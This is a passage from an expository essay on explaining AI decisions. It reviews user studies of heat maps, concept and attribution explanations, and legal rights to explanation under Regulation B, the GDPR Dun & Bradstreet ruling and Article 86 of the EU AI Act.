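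In one example, a language model advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, for a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences roughly located the reason for this advice. After the user isolated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the scores showed that the model had responded to the relevant facts, and the tool's faithfulness measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

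Ten people made explanations with the tool. The four novices rated it harder to use than the six people with machine-learning experience did (3.0 versus 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use), but more helpful for understanding the language model (6.3 versus 5.8). Four other people, all trained in machine learning, then compared these explanations with two automatic ones and preferred the human-made version 64% of the time.

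That is a preference among experts, and Boyle and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the language model's behavior better. People may also group words until the result matches the reason they expected. The tool displays deletion and insertion curves to guard against this, but those measures have the weaknesses found in tests on networks, and a novice would need to know what the curves mean.

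### When a heat map is still the better choice

Most of these comparisons were run by the inventors of the winning method. The choice of task is a bigger worry than outright bias, because inventors tend to test what their display shows best. The students with graphs of hidden patches answered questions about hidden patches, and ConEx users matched concepts. HIVE's researchers tested no method of their own and found no clear winner. In the MorphoSHAP study, people did slightly better with the explanation they liked least, which suggests that ratings can be a poor guide to how well an explanation works.

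Heat maps remain a good choice when users need to know where in an image to look. A radiologist deciding where to look again has little use for a list of concepts, and an engineer who sees a watermark highlighted can act on it. Heat maps can also reveal faults that nobody has thought of. TCAV can test whether a model relies on snow only if someone suggests snow, while a heat map may highlight it without that suggestion. CRAFT can also find unexpected concepts, but it needs many photographs and someone to interpret the crops, whereas Grad-CAM took about 0.02 seconds per image in Prabhakaran and colleagues' measurements.

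The graphs did much better than heat maps on questions about what would happen if part of a picture changed, though users with access to the model can do better still by making the change and running it again. Concepts have the best evidence so far, mainly from CRAFT, for showing what the network responded to within a region. For deciding whether to accept a single prediction, none of the explanations in HIVE was reliable enough to recommend over a heat map, and a few photographs of the predicted species may help more than changing the type of explanation.

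## Interviews, deployed systems and legal duties to explain

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the task and paid people to do it. People who already use an AI system, or whose lives it affects, have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. In some cases the law entitles them to one.

### What birdwatchers wanted from an app

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of its users for about an hour each. (Sunnie Kim also led HIVE.) Some participants knew almost nothing about birds or AI, while others worked with one or the other.

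Kim and colleagues showed participants three real identifications by Merlin. One was right, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each came with four explanations: a heat map, similar training photographs, a list of named concepts with numbers, and prototypes that matched parts of the bird to parts of other photographs. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up the explanations and told participants they had done so.

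Heat maps divided opinion the most. Some people called them intuitive or fun, but half the participants found them too coarse or uninformative. A common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird", and one participant asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" A few learned something about the app's mistakes. When Merlin called a marsh wren a house wren, one participant, an expert in both birds and AI, noticed that the map had not highlighted the features that separate the species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow.

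Fourteen people preferred the prototypes, which they found similar to how birders teach one another. Their preference doesn't show that prototypes lead to better decisions. In HIVE, people who saw prototypes still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

Before seeing any of the explanations, participants had asked for more practical things. Eight wanted the app to show how confident it was. Participants also wanted to know how to take photographs that the app would identify correctly. One asked of heat maps and similar photographs, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Some had already tested the app themselves, by playing Merlin sounds that were not made by birds or by removing the location from a query to see whether the answer changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same procedure to engineers.

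Fourteen participants hoped to learn from the explanations how to identify birds on their own. Heat maps that highlight fine details might help, as they did in the leaf experiment. But one person worried that users would learn the wrong thing from a convincing explanation of a wrong identification.

### Explanations that people write

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain why their answers were correct, either by highlighting words in the passage or by writing a sentence or two. Participants produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. Of the written explanations, 60 copied or paraphrased the passage, and only 6 clarified something or contrasted the right answer with a tempting wrong one. For questions like these, pointing to the relevant sentence may be enough of an explanation.

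The researchers then computed Integrated Gradients and LRP scores for answers from BERT, a 2018 language model. When BERT and the person were both right or both wrong, the overlap with the words people had highlighted was 24% for Integrated Gradients and 22% for LRP. As with the radiologists' outlines, a low overlap doesn't mean the scores were unfaithful.

Another 136 people judged whether AI answers were right, with various kinds of help. Each person saw eight answers, of which four were wrong, and the researchers said that all the answers and explanations came from an AI. These are the results for the groups that saw highlighting, and for a group that saw none:

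| Shown with the passage and the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 79.2% |
| The answer highlighted in the passage | 71.7% |
| Words highlighted by people | 71.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| LRP | 72.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a useful benefit. People rated the human highlights as more helpful than either kind of computed highlights, but no more helpful than highlighting the answer alone.

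Participants rated Integrated Gradients the least helpful method, yet they made the most correct judgements with it. Pafla and colleagues suspect that its odd-looking highlights made people read the passage more carefully, and those people did take longer. Across the whole study, participants recognised 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. That last result depends partly on the test, because the AI was wrong half the time and trusting it often led to errors.

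Pafla and colleagues also noticed a bias in themselves. While preparing the study, they had thought a map was good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. They advise designers not to call such maps explanations, and to offer them as a way of exploring a text.

### What developers say

Developers are generally more satisfied with attributions, and those interviewed in the studies Müller reviewed said heat maps were useful for finding faults. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 37 professionals who regularly use language models for programming. The paper's tool, like CafGa, computes Shapley values for whole phrases of a prompt.

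In one of their examples, the last requirement in a request for some code gets almost no score. The model may have ignored that requirement, in which case the code could be faulty, or perhaps it would have written the same code anyway. A developer can't tell which from the score, but can read or run the code. The professionals said the scores were meaningful and gave them more confidence in their decisions. The survey didn't test whether they caught more faults.

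### Explaining financial advice

French law requires sellers of life insurance to explain why a contract suits a client's stated needs. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, tested whether such explanations help. They built Robex, a simplified robo-advisor (software that recommends investments automatically). Its explanations linked the recommended contract to the client's characteristics, such as goals and existing investments.

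*Quel degré de contrôle*, Bertrand's (2023) slides on the study, describes the experiment as having 256 participants in eight groups. Half the participants received a suitable recommendation and half an unsuitable one. Within each half, one group got no explanation, two got charts and one got a conversational explanation. The researchers then asked participants, for example, how risky the recommended contract was and what share of the money would go into low-risk funds.

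The explanations did not improve people's understanding or help them accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The conversational version made people trust the advice more, sometimes to their detriment. People who received an unsuitable recommendation understood it less well but did not necessarily reject it. Robex's explanations were not gradient scores, but they had an advantage over most heat maps because they referred to things clients already knew about themselves. Still, someone who learns that an investment goal influenced the recommendation may not know what the recommended funds are.

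Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran a trial with real clients of a French robo-advisor, covering 4,645 contracts. About half of the clients saw a bar chart of how much factors such as their investment horizon and attitude to risk counted in the score behind the recommendation. The chart did not make clients more likely to accept the recommended portfolio. A lack of faithfulness can't explain this result, because the chart came directly from the scoring formula, with no approximation.

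This is weak evidence about understanding, because the trial measured acceptance, and a client who understands a recommendation may have good reason to decline it. The chart also described the typical client with the same risk score, so it was not an attribution for the person looking at it.

### The reasons in a credit refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. It also lets the lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must give applicants the same specific reasons. The circular interpreted existing law,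 so the duty does not depend on it.

Software can turn attribution scores into reasons by picking the factors with the most unfavourable scores and looking up a standard phrase for each. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, and tried it on predictions of who smokes and which customers will leave a phone company. The method computes SHAP scores and separates the features that support the prediction from those that count against it. It then describes each numerical value as above or below average and lists the supporting features in order of importance, with the others as a caveat.

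Rossberg and colleagues compared models that used the most informative features with models whose features lay people had also rated as easy to understand. When people saw the explanations side by side, they preferred those from the second kind of model more often than chance. When they rated the explanations separately, the difference was not statistically significant. Neither test measured whether readers could predict the model's behavior or act on the explanations.

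The reasons a lender gives for a denial can depend on which applicants it uses for comparison. Suppose a lender gives points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 200, and an applicant gets 165. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the lender can choose the reasons for denying her by comparing her points on each factor with either the average for applicants who just passed or the average for all applicants.

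| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 56 | 6 | 77 | 27 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 52 | 22 | 54 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 58 | 18 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 47 | 2 | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 165 | 205 | 40 | 237 | 72 |

Because this model simply adds up points, each shortfall is the size of the factor's Shapley value, with the chosen group of applicants as the baseline. If the lender gives two reasons and uses the first comparison, the notice might read:

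> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are: ratio of debt to income; length of credit history.

With the second comparison, the reasons would be income and the ratio of debt to income. Both notices are accurate.

Even if the applicant raised both factors in the first notice to the average for people who just passed, she would gain 32 points and reach 197, and the lender would refuse her again. She could easily take the notice as a list of things to fix, but it doesn't include her 35-point shortfall, how many points she would gain by paying off $1,000, or whether a higher income would be an easier way to pass. If she took out a new loan to consolidate her debts, she might lose points for recent applications. If the lender used a neural network instead of the points system, she couldn't even be sure that lowering her debt would help, because complete and linear attributions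 don't guarantee the direction of an effect.

The notice does help her spot errors. If it cites debts she doesn't have, she knows the lender's data is wrong and can dispute it. This may be the best argument for giving principal reasons, and it requires only that the listed factors actually counted against her.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups these notices with counterfactual explanations because both single out a few features. It warns that both give lenders power over the people they are supposed to inform, and argues that lenders should at least disclose how they generate the explanations. In the example, this disclosure would tell the applicant which group the lender had compared her with, and so help her see why income was missing from the list.

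### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

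The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to the claimant, CK, but the firm still gave her nothing more. A court in Vienna, which had to decide whether to enforce that finding, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

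The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the firm used them.

The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough for CK, because the GDPR requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. It reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

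The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, even though it had told CK about a different result. A clear account of a calculation it didn't use would not satisfy the ruling.

CK may still be unable to check that explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year. The Court of Justice did not make that list a general requirement. If a firm objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

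Lawyers have drawn different conclusions about formulas. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas". That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which cites official guidelines saying that firms do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. But the judgment says only that a formula is not enough by itself, so a claimant could still argue that she also needs one to contest a particular decision. CDBF, a Swiss commentary on banking law, reports that the Vienna court had ruled that CK was entitled to the formula, but according to the judgment, this was the expert's view. The Vienna court thought that only such disclosure would let her verify the explanation, and asked whether EU law required it.

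The judgment doesn't mention attribution scores, but they could provide part of what it requires. A list of scores for inputs with familiar names can show which data counted and how much, relative to some baseline. The GDPR's preamble recommends visualisation where appropriate. But the scores alone would not describe the procedure or, for a neural network, reliably show what would have changed the result. A firm could test which changes would have altered the result by running the model again on altered data. For the lender with the points system, a short table of the applicant's points, with the pass mark and an example of what would have been enough, would probably come close to meeting the court's requirements.

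Meeting the legal duties to explain a decision would not guarantee that the applicant understood it. Bertrand and colleagues warned in 2023 that their disappointing results with Robex might also apply to explanations under the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken".

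Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would probably rely on the GDPR. Article 86 should matter more when a person makes the final decision with the help of AI, because the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The article will seldom help a patient whose doctor has used a heat map, because it covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and most medical imaging software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act.

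Article 86, the right to an explanation, was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Whether it also postponed the right to an explanation is less clear. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment delayed requirements in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that wording its date stayed the same. But the rules that define high-risk systems are also in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

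An attribution could identify some of the main elements of a decision, such as the factors that most lowered an applicant's credit score. The article doesn't specify whether "main elements" means the factors inside the model or the reasons of the organisation that used it, so lawyers could disagree. An attribution can't explain the role the AI system played in the decision. If a bank employee saw a good score but refused the loan because of a suspicious document, even a perfectly faithful attribution would explain only the score, not the refusal.
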